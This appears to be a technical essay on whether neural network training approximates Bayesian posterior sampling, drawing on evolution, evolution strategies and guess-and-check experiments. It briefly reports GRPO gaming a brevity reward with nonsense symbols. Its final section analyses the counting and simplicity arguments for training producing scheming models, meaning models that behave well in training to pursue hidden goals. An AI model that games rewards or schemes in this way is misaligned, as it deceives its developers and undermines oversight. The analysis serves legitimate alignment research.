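In an infinite population, equally fit types keep their shares for ever. In a finite one, chance births and deaths change the shares until only one type is left, which is called genetic drift. In the Moran model of drift, which copies one individual and removes another at each step, a type exactly as fit as the rest takes over with a probability equal to its starting share. In the earlier example of 80 corner-seekers and 20 cheese-seekers with equal scores, about 80 populations in 100 would therefore end up with only corner-seekers. The surviving type is thus a single draw from the starting distribution, which resembles the sampling claim about gradient training, with whole populations in place of training runs. So if all the agents in one population end up with the same goal, that is poor evidence that selection favoured it.

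Drift also eliminates better types. In a large Moran population, the descendants of a single individual with relative fitness r take over with probability 1 − 1/r, so a new type that is 10% fitter disappears about 91% of the time. Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis with a small prior may need a lot of evidence to prevail, but chance does not eliminate it while the evidence favours it.

Miller-Dickson, Rose and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating evolution as a learning algorithm*, compared a Moran population with an explicit Bayesian learner. The task was to identify the fitter of two types, one twice as fit as the other. In a population of 1,000, the average share of the fitter type levelled off after about 10,000 steps, while the Bayesian learner's average confidence levelled off after about 100. The learner's confidence varied more from run to run. But the learner had one large advantage, because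 at every step it could choose the mix of types that would make the next birth and death most informative. A Moran step also replaces only one individual, so 10,000 steps amount to about ten generations. A Bayesian observer that could only watch the births and deaths in a naturally evolving population identified the fitter type about as reliably as picking the majority type would.

### Fitness that depends on the population

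Fitness often depends on how common each type is, but a likelihood does not depend on how many people believe the hypothesis. Harper therefore describes Bayesian inference as a special case of the replicator equation. Suppose two types eat different foods, and the fitness of each is 2 minus its own share. From shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the fitnesses are 1.2 and 1.8, and the next shares are 0.73 and 0.27. The population moves towards an even mix and stays there, whereas Bayesian updating on decisive evidence would end with one type.

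Some of the mathematics of inference still applies. Harper proves that when a population is near a mix that rare newcomers cannot invade, the KL divergence from that mix to the current population falls at every step. In the example, it falls from 0.22 to 0.12 in one generation. The population therefore approaches a stable arrangement among competitors rather than a truth about the environment.

Many training algorithms make fitness frequency-dependent by design. If an algorithm keeps the best fifth of its agents, an agent with a score of 0.7 survives in a weak population but not in a strong one. The dependence is clearer when agents compete against each other, because the score itself depends on the opponents.

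Departing from Bayes' rule in this way can be useful. Pathiraja and Wacker (2024), in *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics*, extended the correspondence with filtering to continuous time and continuous traits. When fitness measures only how well a trait fits the latest observation, their evolutionary equation converges to the standard equation for Bayesian filtering. They then added a term that rewards individuals for resembling the population's average or for differing from it. With this term, the population no longer follows the filtering distribution, but the term can help when the observer's model of the hidden state has an unknown bias. For linear models with Gaussian noise, one setting of the term minimises the long-run error and makes the population's spread an accurate measure of it. In most of the one-dimensional cases they solved, this setting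 requires fitness to depend on the population.

### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies move a single set of weights θ towards the random perturbations that score best. They do not maintain lasting types, because each step creates and scores a new population around θ. This is close to the randomised trial that Iacovacci describes, except that a programmer draws the mutations and can guarantee that they are random.

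Let F(θ) be the reward and ε a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. The average reward of the perturbed population is

F_σ(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)]

where σ sets the size of the perturbations. To find its gradient, write z for the perturbed weights θ + σε. Their density is proportional to exp(−‖z − θ‖²/(2σ²)), and its derivative with respect to θ is the density itself times (z − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ. Therefore

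∇F_σ(θ) = (1/σ) × E[F(θ + σε) × ε]

With N perturbations and rewards R₁ to R_N, the estimate is (1/(Nσ)) Σ Rᵢεᵢ. The algorithm never differentiates F, so it works even if the reward is a count of correct answers.

The estimate is an unbiased gradient of the smoothed reward F_σ, not of F. Suppose the reward has two Gaussian-shaped peaks along one weight, a narrow one of height 1 and width 0.1 and a broad one of height 0.8 and width 1. Smoothing multiplies a peak's height by width/√(width² + σ²). With σ = 0.3, the narrow peak shrinks to 0.32 and the broad one only to 0.77, so the broad peak becomes the higher one. With σ = 0.01, the heights hardly change and the narrow peak stays higher. Evolution strategies therefore favour solutions that tolerate disturbances to the weights, and σ sets the size of those disturbances.

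Lehman and co-authors tested this in *ES is more than just a traditional finite-difference approximator* (2018). They trained a network of nearly 167,000 weights with evolution strategies and with a conventional finite-difference method, which estimates the gradient of F at a single point. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the networks trained with evolution strategies were more robust to changes in their weights. In 2017, Zhang and co-authors found that with a large enough population, evolution strategies could approach SGD's performance on an image network with about three million weights.

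This preference for robust solutions has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose F is a log-likelihood and the algorithm also applies weight decay. Let Q be the Gaussian cloud of perturbed weights. The KL divergence from Q to the posterior is

KL(Q‖posterior) = −F_σ(θ) + KL(Q‖prior) + constant

For a Gaussian prior centred on zero, KL(Q‖prior) is the weight-decay penalty plus a constant. Evolution strategies therefore search for the Gaussian of width σ that best approximates the posterior. Like other fits that minimise KL(Q‖posterior), this Gaussian tends to cover a single peak, and it fits peaks narrower than σ poorly.

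### Mutating a single network

A simpler form of neuroevolution mutates all the weights of one network and keeps either the mutant or the parent. Whitelam et al. proved in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2021) that, for small mutations, this is equivalent to gradient descent on the loss with Gaussian noise.

Suppose each component of a mutation s is Gaussian with variance σ². The algorithm keeps every mutant that lowers the loss, and keeps one that raises the loss by ΔL with probability exp(−ΔL/T). For a small mutation, ΔL is about s · ∇L. All the downhill mutants survive, but a fraction of about (s · ∇L)/T of the uphill ones do not. Without these rejections the moves would average to zero. With them, the average move is

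−(σ²/(2T)) × ∇L

and the noise around it has a variance of about σ². With a step size η of σ²/(2T), this is the update of SGLD, which samples from a posterior at temperature T, and weight decay again supplies the prior. If σ and T are both 0.01, η is 0.005.

Because there is only one network here, the posterior describes where its weights would be found over a very long run, not shares in a population. Barriers between basins slow this process just as they slow SGLD. If T is zero, only improvements survive. The average move still points downhill, but its length is about 0.4σ however steep the slope is. The noise then no longer matches a fixed temperature, so the posterior interpretation fails.

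Whitelam and co-authors also found the correspondence in simulations of shallow and deep networks with mutations of finite size. The correspondence applies to averages over many independent runs. With large mutations, a network can jump over a barrier that gradient descent would have to climb, and the slope no longer gives a good approximation of ΔL.

### Population-based training

Jaderberg and co-authors introduced population-based training in 2017 as a way to tune hyperparameters, which are training settings such as the learning rate. Many networks train in parallel by gradient descent, each with its own settings. From time to time, a network that is doing badly copies the weights and settings of one that is doing well, then changes the settings at random. In their reinforcement-learning experiments, agents in the bottom fifth copied agents from the top fifth and multiplied each setting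 by 0.8 or 1.2. The surviving networks end up with a schedule of settings that changes during training, which a search for one fixed value could not find.

Selection acts on the score at the time of each comparison, so it favours settings that bring quick gains from the current weights. Lowering the learning rate, for example, reduces oscillation around a minimum and so improves the score almost at once, but it also slows later progress. If comparisons are too frequent, selection may lower the population's learning rate too early.

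Copying the weights also spreads traits that had no effect on the score. If the mouse with the best learning rate happens to seek the corner, that goal spreads too, even though cheese-seekers would score equally well in the training mazes. In a population of 20 agents, each round can replace four with copies, and after many rounds all 20 may descend from a single ancestor. Counting their goals would then greatly understate how much the outcome could vary across independent training runs.

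### The prior that mutation supplies

The replicator equation can only reweight types that already exist. The types available to selection depend on mutation, which produces some far more often than others.

Suppose one mutant in a hundred is type A, one in a million is type B, and the population produces 1,000 mutants per generation. Type A appears about ten times in every generation, and type B about once in a thousand generations. If both are fitter than the current type, A has usually taken over long before B first appears, even if B is the fittest. Schaper and Louis studied this effect in *The Arrival of the Frequent* (2014), using computer models of evolving populations, including one in which RNA sequences fold into shapes. The time until a shape first appeared was roughly inversely proportional to the share of all sequences that fold into it. Common shapes could take over the population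 even when mutation could produce much fitter ones.

The common types also tend to be simple. In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (2022), Johnston and co-authors examined protein complexes, RNA shapes and a model of gene regulation, and found that simple and symmetric structures were far more common than they would be if all possible structures were equally likely. They explain this with the same argument from short descriptions that Valle Pérez and colleagues apply to neural networks. By this argument, symmetry can become common without being useful.

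In an evolved network, mutations are random changes to the weights, and the parameter-function map determines which policies they produce. If more weight settings produce "go to the corner" than "go to the cheese", a population that starts from random weights will probably find "go to the corner" first. After that, the outcome depends on how easily mutation leads from one policy to the other, and the share of all weight settings that produces each policy is only a rough guide to this. In the RNA model, too, the neighbours of a sequence were not a random sample of all sequences.

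Data alone can overcome a low prior, but not this bias. A Bayesian who gives B a prior of one in a million needs about 20 observations that each favour B by 2 to 1 to reach even odds. In a population without B, evidence favouring B has no effect until a mutation produces it, so overcoming the bias depends on time and population size as well as data.

### Evolution strategies for language models

Until recently, researchers had applied evolution strategies to networks with at most a few million weights, often with populations of 10,000 or more. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned language models with up to eight billion weights, using a population of only 30. They compared the method with two forms of gradient-based reinforcement learning, PPO and GRPO. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several answers to each question from one model and raises the probability of those that score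 above the group's average. The main task was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points across seven models, compared with 17.9 for PPO and at most 21.4 for GRPO.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same implementation of evolution strategies with a different one of GRPO, and found GRPO ahead in seven of eight comparisons. Two models appear in both studies, with the following accuracies on Countdown in percent:

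| Model | ES, Qiu and colleagues | Best GRPO, Qiu and colleagues | ES, Abdi and colleagues | GRPO, Abdi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 37.3 | 14.8 | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.8 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 37.6 |

The teams' results for evolution strategies on the Llama model are nearly the same, while their results for GRPO differ by a factor of more than two on both models. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from how well each team ran GRPO. Abdi and colleagues describe evolution strategies as within three or four points of GRPO. This is true of most of their comparisons, but the gap is 22 points for the Llama model on Countdown.

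The methods differ more clearly in the solutions they reach. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for the brevity of its answers and measured how far its behaviour moved from that of the original model. One setting of evolution strategies reached a reward of 0.919 with a KL divergence of 0.81, while the best setting of GRPO reached 0.911 with a divergence of 1.59. With little or no penalty on divergence, GRPO sometimes learned to earn the reward for brevity by outputting a few nonsensical symbols. Evolution strategies never did this, even though they had no such penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that such a model usually has neighbours in weight space that score badly, so smoothing removes its advantage. Smoothing would not have this effect on an exploit that survives small changes to the weights. They ran each setting only four times and did not test the explanation directly.

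GRPO and evolution strategies also differ in the range of answers the trained model gives. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of single answers and the chance that at least one of 16 or 32 sampled answers is correct. GRPO gained more on single answers. But after training on easy mathematics problems, it fell below the original model at both 16 and 32 samples in 15 of 18 comparisons, while evolution strategies improved the averages at 1, 16 and 32 samples.

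The replicator equation helps explain how GRPO loses variety. Suppose a model gives one correct answer with probability 0.4, another correct answer with probability 0.1, and wrong answers otherwise, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. Under the replicator equation, selection in proportion to reward would remove the wrong answers and leave the correct ones at 4 to 1, as Bayes' rule would. A plain policy gradient instead changes each answer's score by its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.5, so their scores rise by 0.2 and 0.05, and with a step size of 1 the ratio between their probabilities grows from 4 to about 4.6. Repeated steps concentrate the model on the answer that was already more common. Ba and colleagues cite a formula for this loss of variety, and observed the loss in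 GRPO but not in evolution strategies.

They attribute the advantage of evolution strategies to the diversity of the perturbed population. If two models solve a problem with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1, one attempt from each succeeds with probability 0.55, whereas two attempts from a model with the average probability of 0.3 succeed with probability 0.51. This calculation applies to the population, and Ba and colleagues prove that the single updated model has the same benefit only under further conditions. Qiu and colleagues' scoring method may also matter. Each perturbed model always gives its most probable answer, so making that answer more probable does not increase the reward.

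Evolution strategies also move the weights much further than GRPO does. Abdi and colleagues found that the total change after 500 steps on Countdown was about a thousand times larger. GRPO left about 95% of the weights practically unchanged, while evolution strategies altered most of them. Much of this movement may be a random walk, because in a finite population the weighted perturbations don't fully cancel in directions that don't affect the reward. With 30 perturbations and an update scale of 0.0005 (one of the values Qiu and colleagues used), chance alone would change a typical weight by about 0.002 over 500 steps, which is 2,000 times the threshold below which Abdi and colleagues count a weight as unchanged.

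Researchers disagree about whether this drift in the weights does harm. As training on Countdown continued, the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, an unrelated test of common sense, fell to about 10% below its best value and kept falling after performance on Countdown had levelled off. Abdi and colleagues attribute this to the size and density of the weight changes. Ba and colleagues found that the larger changes to individual weights account for the gains on the task and that most of the smaller ones have little effect. With suitable settings, the models in their experiments largely kept their other abilities despite the drift. They attribute the earlier losses to overfitting on small training sets; Abdi and colleagues had used only 200 examples per task.

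## Tests that compare gradient descent with sampling

Researchers have tested whether training amounts to sampling from a posterior or whether the optimiser adds its own bias. They draw a network's weights at random, keep only the draws that fit the training data, and compare their accuracy on new data with that of trained networks. If the two are equally accurate, the architecture and the distribution of weights are enough to explain generalisation. If the trained networks do better, the optimiser also contributes. Researchers have made this comparison on small networks in several ways, and the results conflict.

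### Three versions of the volume hypothesis

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, distinguish stronger and weaker versions of the volume hypothesis. In the strong version, training draws networks from the Bayesian posterior, so one low-loss solution can be more probable than another with equal loss only if it fills more of weight space, as measured by the prior.

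They think this is probably false of real networks, for two reasons. It holds in principle for SGLD, but only after unrealistically long training. With ordinary SGD, the weights also have the wrong distribution within a single bowl of the loss surface. Suppose the loss is quadratic, with curvatures of 1 and 4 in two directions, and the starting weights have a variance of 1 in both. After gradient descent has run for time t, the variances are e^(−2t) and e^(−8t). At t = 1 the first is about 400 times the second, whereas in a posterior with a broad prior it would be four times the second. Noise would correct this only if it were equally strong in every direction, and the noise in SGD is not.

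The basin version applies only to the choice between low-loss regions. It holds that the probability of ending in a region is proportional to the prior volume of the basin that contains it. If a basin means all the starting points that lead to the region, this is almost true by definition for plain gradient descent. The claim explains generalisation only if large basins also contain large volumes of low-loss weights, as Mingard and colleagues assume.

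A third version compares two regions A and B that both have low training loss:

log [P(A)/P(B)] = log [volume of A / volume of B] + log [mean density in A / mean density in B]

Here P is the probability that training ends in a region, and the density at a point is how likely training is to end there relative to how likely it is to start there under the initial distribution. Under the strong version, the density term is zero for regions of equal loss. The restricted version requires only that the volume term be larger than the density term for suitable choices of A and B. For example, if A has a million times the volume of B and the density is 100 times higher in B, training still ends in A ten thousand times as often as in B.

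### Guessing weights until they fit

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and co-authors proposed the volume hypothesis in the form that most later experiments test, which is that among weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill much more volume than those that do not. Their main method, guess and check, draws complete sets of weights from a fixed distribution until one classifies every training example correctly. This samples exactly from a posterior with a 0–1 likelihood, but it takes a lot of compute. A random labelling matches 16 binary labels once in 65,536 tries and 32 labels once in 4.3 billion.

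They compared guessed and trained networks that had similar training losses. Multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network by a positive constant changes its loss but not its classifications, so they first divided each network's output by a measure of the size of its weights. Within each band of this normalised loss, the guessed networks and those trained with SGD had similar test accuracy. They concluded that the bias of SGD is a secondary effect.

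*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) traced this result to the starting weights. Chiang and co-authors had drawn each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, a much wider range than usual. These weights make the network's outputs large, so the loss is close to zero as soon as the network classifies the training examples correctly. The gradients then vanish, and SGD stops before it has moved the boundary away from the examples.

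Peleg and Hein fitted 2,000 LeNet networks with SGD and another 2,000 with guess and check, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With the standard scaling of the starting weights, SGD's average rose to 96.3%, while the average for guess and check stayed the same because that method does not depend on the scale. SGD also improved almost all of the networks that guess and check had found when it started from them, although they already fitted the data perfectly.

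This is evidence against the strong version of the hypothesis on this task, and probably against the restricted version too. Let A be the networks with about 96% accuracy and B those with about 83%. If most guessed networks are in B and most trained networks are in A, the density term outweighs the volume term.

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of LeNet, a fully connected network and a small residual network. Each task was to distinguish two classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10, with at most 32 training images. SGD became more accurate as the networks became wider, but width had little effect on the accuracy of guess and check or on the probability that a random network fitted the data. They therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD, which found decision boundaries further from the training examples in wider networks.

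Chiang and co-authors reported that greater width also improves accuracy under guess and check. Peleg and Hein reproduced this result with the original normalisation of the loss. But when they normalised by an estimate of how steeply the output varies with the input, accuracy among networks with similar loss fell as width increased. They therefore base their conclusions mainly on average test accuracy, which needs no normalisation.

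Peleg and Hein found that adding depth made guess and check less accurate in every case they tested, while the accuracy of SGD either fell too or stayed level. Random deep networks also fitted the data less often than shallower ones. Peleg and Hein attribute these effects to the architecture, but they do not claim that depth is harmful in general. They note that deep networks are known to generalise well with more data, and speculate that this is also true of guess and check, which nobody can run at that scale.

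### What theory predicts for width and depth

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves results for matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network. The task is to recover a low-rank matrix, one with few independent rows, from too few measurements to determine it. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. The learner represents the matrix as a product of several weight matrices, optionally with a nonlinear function between them. The number of weight matrices is the depth, and their inner dimension is the width.

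Alexander and colleagues' first theorem is that, as the width grows, guess and check becomes no better than drawing one set of weights and ignoring the data. For Gaussian weights, the difference between the two shrinks at least as fast as 1/√width. This happens because the entries of a very wide random product become independent Gaussian numbers, so fitting some measurements provides no information about unmeasured combinations of entries. An earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent from small starting weights recovers the matrix in a case with two linear factors and suitable measurements. As far as Alexander and colleagues know, the two results together are the first proof that guess and check can be worse than gradient descent.

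This is the same limit in which a wide network becomes a Gaussian process. In the earlier example with two images, knowing one image's label helped predict the other's because the outputs for them had a correlation of 0.9. In matrix factorisation, each column of the matrix is the network's output for an input perpendicular to all the others. The theorem assumes an antisymmetric nonlinearity, which makes the correlation between such outputs zero. Natural images are not perpendicular, so a wide image network's performance need not fall to chance, and the performance of Peleg and Hein's networks did not.

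The second theorem is that the probability of guess and check failing to generalise falls in proportion to 1/depth. A product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one, because small differences in how much each factor stretches different directions compound. If every factor stretched one direction 20% more than another, twenty factors would stretch it 38 times as much as the other. The theorem assumes that the true matrix has rank one, so added depth moves the prior towards the right answer. More depth would presumably not help if the true matrix had full rank.

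Alexander and colleagues checked both trends on 5 × 5 matrices of rank one with 15 measurements. Guess and check did worse as width increased and better as depth increased, while gradient descent did well throughout, although less so with a leaky ReLU. The theorems also have limits. The one on width assumes a fixed threshold for how closely the guesses must fit the data, so it does not rule out good generalisation under a stricter threshold. The one on depth uses a differently normalised prior.

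Other theorems guarantee that random networks that fit the data generalise if a small network can explain the data. Consider a layer with 1,000 units, of which the explanation needs only 10. The weights must compute the right function among those 10 units and stop the other 990 from influencing them. This fixes about 10 × 1,000 weights and leaves the rest of the million free. Random weights therefore compute the function far more often than a count of all the weights would suggest. By the PAC-Bayes bound described earlier, this higher prior probability lowers the upper limit on the error of guess and check.

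Buzaglo and co-authors proved such a result in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) for weights that take a limited set of values. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended it to continuous weights, where no weight can be exactly right and the small network must tolerate slight errors. If a ReLU network of width w and depth d explains the data, a random fitting network of width W and depth D has an error of order

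wdWD/n

up to logarithmic factors. Doubling W doubles the number of examples needed for the same guarantee, while the number of weights roughly quadruples. For a fixed number of examples, the guarantee still weakens as the network becomes wider, so it is compatible with the theorem on width in matrix factorisation. Madhow and Wang also prove a weaker guarantee for data in which an adversary has changed some of the labels. These are upper limits on error, and they leave open whether gradient descent does better.

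### Estimating how many networks reach each accuracy

Guess and check cannot handle hundreds of training examples. An alternative uses the density of states, which in statistical physics is the number of configurations of a system at each energy. For a neural network, it is the volume of weight space at each combination of training and test performance. The logarithm of this volume is called the entropy.

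Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, estimated how common each test accuracy is for a small fully connected network that separates points on a spiral. Among networks with no training errors, the most common test accuracies were very high, and they rose with depth. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended the approach to four tasks and found that typical networks at low training loss generalised as well as or better than those trained with SGD. In the 2026 journal version, they add that the advantage is larger in narrower networks.

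These results seem to contradict those of Peleg and Hein. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) proposed that the amount of training data explains the difference. They estimated the density of states for networks trained on 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), using all ten classes. To make this feasible, they restricted every weight to −1 or +1. A base network and a deeper one had about 76,000 weights each, and a wider one had about 152,000.

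Their method, the Wang–Landau algorithm, is a random walk through weight space that learns to spend equal time at every accuracy. Let g(A, Q) be the current estimate of the number of networks with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. At each step the algorithm

- flips a few randomly chosen weights, usually between three and nine
- accepts the change with probability g(old A, Q)/g(new A, Q), or with certainty if this ratio exceeds 1
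- multiplies the estimate for wherever it now stands by a factor f, which makes a return less likely.

The algorithm would otherwise visit common accuracies most often, so their estimates grow until the visits even out. It then replaces f with its square root and repeats the process so the estimates settle. Several walkers covered overlapping ranges of accuracy in parallel, and the longest run took almost four weeks.

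Pakman and colleagues took the most common test accuracy among perfectly fitting networks as the result of random sampling. For the base network on MNIST it was 28.5% with 30 images, 66.6% with 300 and 75.0% with 600. Full-batch gradient descent reached 58.7%, 83.2% and 88.5%. Its lead in percentage points was:

| Data set and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
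| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

The lead fell in every case between 30 and 300 images, and in all but one between 300 and 600. With small batches it rose in three of the six cases between 300 and 600 images, but by at most 1.1 points, well within the variation between runs. Test accuracies also clustered more tightly around the most common value as the data grew. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias is essential when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

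Part of the shrinkage may be a ceiling effect, since both methods approach 100% accuracy. Between 30 and 600 images, the ratio of random sampling's error rate to that of full-batch gradient descent rose for all three networks on MNIST but fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. For the base network on MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600.

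### Whether the amount of data reconciles the results

The data-size explanation fits the experiments of Pakman and colleagues better than those of Yang and colleagues. Yang and colleagues trained on 40 to 2,500 examples. Their smallest set is close in size to the 32 images of Peleg and Hein, and their range includes the sizes at which Pakman and colleagues still found gradient descent ahead. If the amount of data were the only relevant difference, random sampling should have clearly lost on the smaller sets. The experiments also differ in their tasks, in whether the weights are binary or continuous, and in how well the experimenters tuned the optimiser. The correction of Chiang and co-authors shows that tuning can decide the result.

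The findings on width and depth do not fall into line either:

| Work | Effect of width on random sampling | Effect of depth on random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Chiang and co-authors | better, at equal normalised loss | not compared here |
| Peleg and Hein | little change | worse |
| Alexander and colleagues | worse, down to chance | better |
| Zhang | not compared here | better |
| Pakman and colleagues | slightly better in five of six cases | mixed |

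Some of these differing results are compatible. Alexander and colleagues study a prior that becomes uninformative with width and a target that suits deep products, and neither condition has to hold for images. Peleg and Hein had too little data to test whether depth helps later on. Pakman and colleagues suggest that the discrepancies with Peleg and Hein come from the particular networks and data sets. In both the image experiments and the theory, the advantage of gradient descent over sampling depends on the architecture as well as the optimiser. These results do not establish a general ranking of the two methods.

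Pakman and colleagues also criticise the hypothesis itself. Whether a network generalises well depends on the data used to test it, so the training set alone does not determine which volumes count as good. They prefer to treat simplicity bias as the basic fact and the large volume of good solutions as its consequence.

Networks with equal accuracy can also have learned different solutions. In *The Grokked Illusion*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared two transformers, one trained with AdamW and one sampled, that both added numbers modulo 67 with 100% test accuracy. Each had one layer and about 215,000 weights, and the weights were scaled to the same overall size. They then made both networks memorise 500 random examples while continuing to train on the original data. Test accuracy on the original task fell to about 75% for the AdamW network and about 95% for the sampled one. When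 the new examples instead followed addition modulo 37, accuracy on the original task was about 97% and 100%, respectively.

The sampled network's weights were also spread over many more directions. One attention matrix had an effective rank of 97, compared with 2 in the trained network. Zhang and colleagues argue that this spare capacity protects what the network has learned. But they compared only one original network of each kind, and the training losses of the two differed slightly. In an earlier paper, *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, the same group compared gradient-based training to cooling a liquid so quickly that it becomes glass. They argued that the optimiser can trap a network in a solution that does not generalise, which would mean that its bias can be harmful.

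### Sampling the posterior of a larger network

Other researchers have sampled the posterior with Markov chains, which move through weight space in small steps and so don't rely on randomly guessing weights that fit the data. These researchers usually average the predictions of many samples. Wenzel and co-authors (2020), in *How Good Is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, tested this with a residual network on CIFAR-10 and a recurrent network on film reviews. The averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained with SGD. They improved when the researchers lowered the temperature T below 1, which raises the posterior to the power 1/T. At T = 0.1, for example, odds of 2 to 1 become odds of 1,024 to 1.

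This "cold posterior" effect is a problem for the claim that SGD samples from the ordinary posterior. If SGD did, averaging over many posterior samples should give better predictions than one SGD run, but it gives worse ones. The effect could also come from an inaccurate sampler, a poor prior or a likelihood that does not describe the data.

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov and co-authors (2021) addressed the first possibility with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method treats the weights as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random push, and simulates its path over the loss surface. It then accepts or rejects the end point to correct for errors in the simulation. Each simulation step uses the gradient over the whole training set, and the experiments needed hundreds of specialised processors even for small networks.

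At a temperature of 1, the averaged predictions were more accurate than those of standard training and of ensembles of separately trained networks. Izmailov and co-authors found little evidence of a cold posterior effect and attribute the earlier finding largely to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image. These copies are not independent observations, so the loss no longer corresponds to a proper likelihood. Sampling and training differed most on inputs unlike the training data. The posterior average did surprisingly badly on corrupted images, while conventionally trained networks were more robust.

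Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, objects that the sampler, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, did not cover the posterior. The sampler follows gradients, so if a chain starts from random weights, runs downhill and never leaves the region it reaches, its samples depend on where the gradients led it as well as on the volumes of the alternative regions. Izmailov and co-authors compared separate chains and found that they agreed well in their predictions but less well in their weights. The agreement in predictions is some evidence of adequate coverage, but chains that all use gradients could all miss the same regions. Guess and check avoids this problem but is practical only with tiny training sets.

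An average over samples also differs from guess and check, which produces a single network. If three networks each misclassify 10% of images, and no two misclassify the same image, their majority vote makes no errors. The posterior average can therefore be more accurate than an SGD network even if a typical sample is less accurate.

### Networks and tasks beyond the reach of these tests

The closest of these tests to a language model used a transformer that added numbers modulo 67. Yang and colleagues included a language task, but they varied only a small output network on top of a frozen encoder, so most of the weights came from ordinary training. Guessing weights at random is infeasible for larger networks. Scherlis and Belrose used a method for measuring the volume around a trained network to estimate that random weights would reproduce the behaviour of Pythia 31M, a language model with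 31 million weights, about once in 10^(360 million) draws. The chance of drawing an equally good model may be higher, because models that behave differently may perform just as well, but the estimate gives an idea of the scale.

None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, though guess and check would extend to it in principle. An experimenter could draw random policies, keep those that earn nearly the full reward in the training mazes, then move the cheese and count how many go to it. The same count for trained agents would show whether reinforcement learning makes corner-seekers more or less common than their volume predicts. The experimenter would have to choose how much reward counts as fitting the data, and random policies would rarely meet that threshold except in the simplest mazes.

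## The dispute over whether training favours scheming

Arguments about scheming concern which goal a model ends up with when several would lead it to behave equally well in training, a question similar to the one the sampling tests address for accuracy. A schemer pursues a goal that lies beyond its training and behaves well in training as a means to that goal. If a capable model can tell that it is in training, and that poor results would lead its developers to change its weights, then almost any long-term goal gives it a reason to do the task well. Its training record would match that of a model that pursues the intended goal, so any difference in probability between the two has to come from the inductive bias.

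### The counting argument

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) illustrates the argument with three people who follow the Bible perfectly, each corresponding to a kind of model. Jesus shares God's values, like a model with the intended goal built in. Martin Luther wants to do what the Bible says and studies it to find out what that is, like a model with a pointer to the intended goal (an internal reference to a concept it has already learned). Blaise Pascal wants to stay out of hell and could otherwise care about anything, like a schemer. Hubinger counts one Jesus, several Luthers and an enormous number of Pascals. There are several Luthers because there are several equivalent ways to point at the same text.

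Carlsmith separates a strict version of the argument from a hazy one. In the strict version, more schemers than non-schemers would earn high reward, so SGD should, other things equal, produce a schemer. He does not rely on this, because SGD might favour one class of model regardless of how many members it has. The hazy version is only that training could produce a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. Carlsmith calls this "not especially principled" but finds it persuasive. His argument assumes a model that pursues goals, understands its situation and would benefit from scheming.

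### The simplicity argument

If almost any long-term goal can lead a model to scheme, training can produce a schemer with a very simple goal. The intended goal, such as following instructions in a helpful, harmless and honest way, may be more complex. Hubinger adds up the complexity of a model's knowledge of the world, its planning procedure and its goal, and assumes that only the goal differs between schemers and other models.

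Carlsmith distinguishes two reasons why training might favour simplicity. Simplicity could contribute to reward, because a simpler algorithm uses fewer weights and the network can use the spare ones to do its task better. Training could also favour simplicity independently of reward, for example through the function prior's bias towards simple functions. He finds the first explanation more compelling and says he has not investigated the second in depth.

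He then estimates how many weights a schemer could save. Suppose a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most a million weights, or a millionth of the network. But a schemer has to represent honesty too, because it needs the concept to predict what its developers reward. It can save only on the pointer that marks one concept as the goal. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, a 50-bit label can identify any of them, so a simpler pointer saves about 50 bits at most. At one weight per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of the network.

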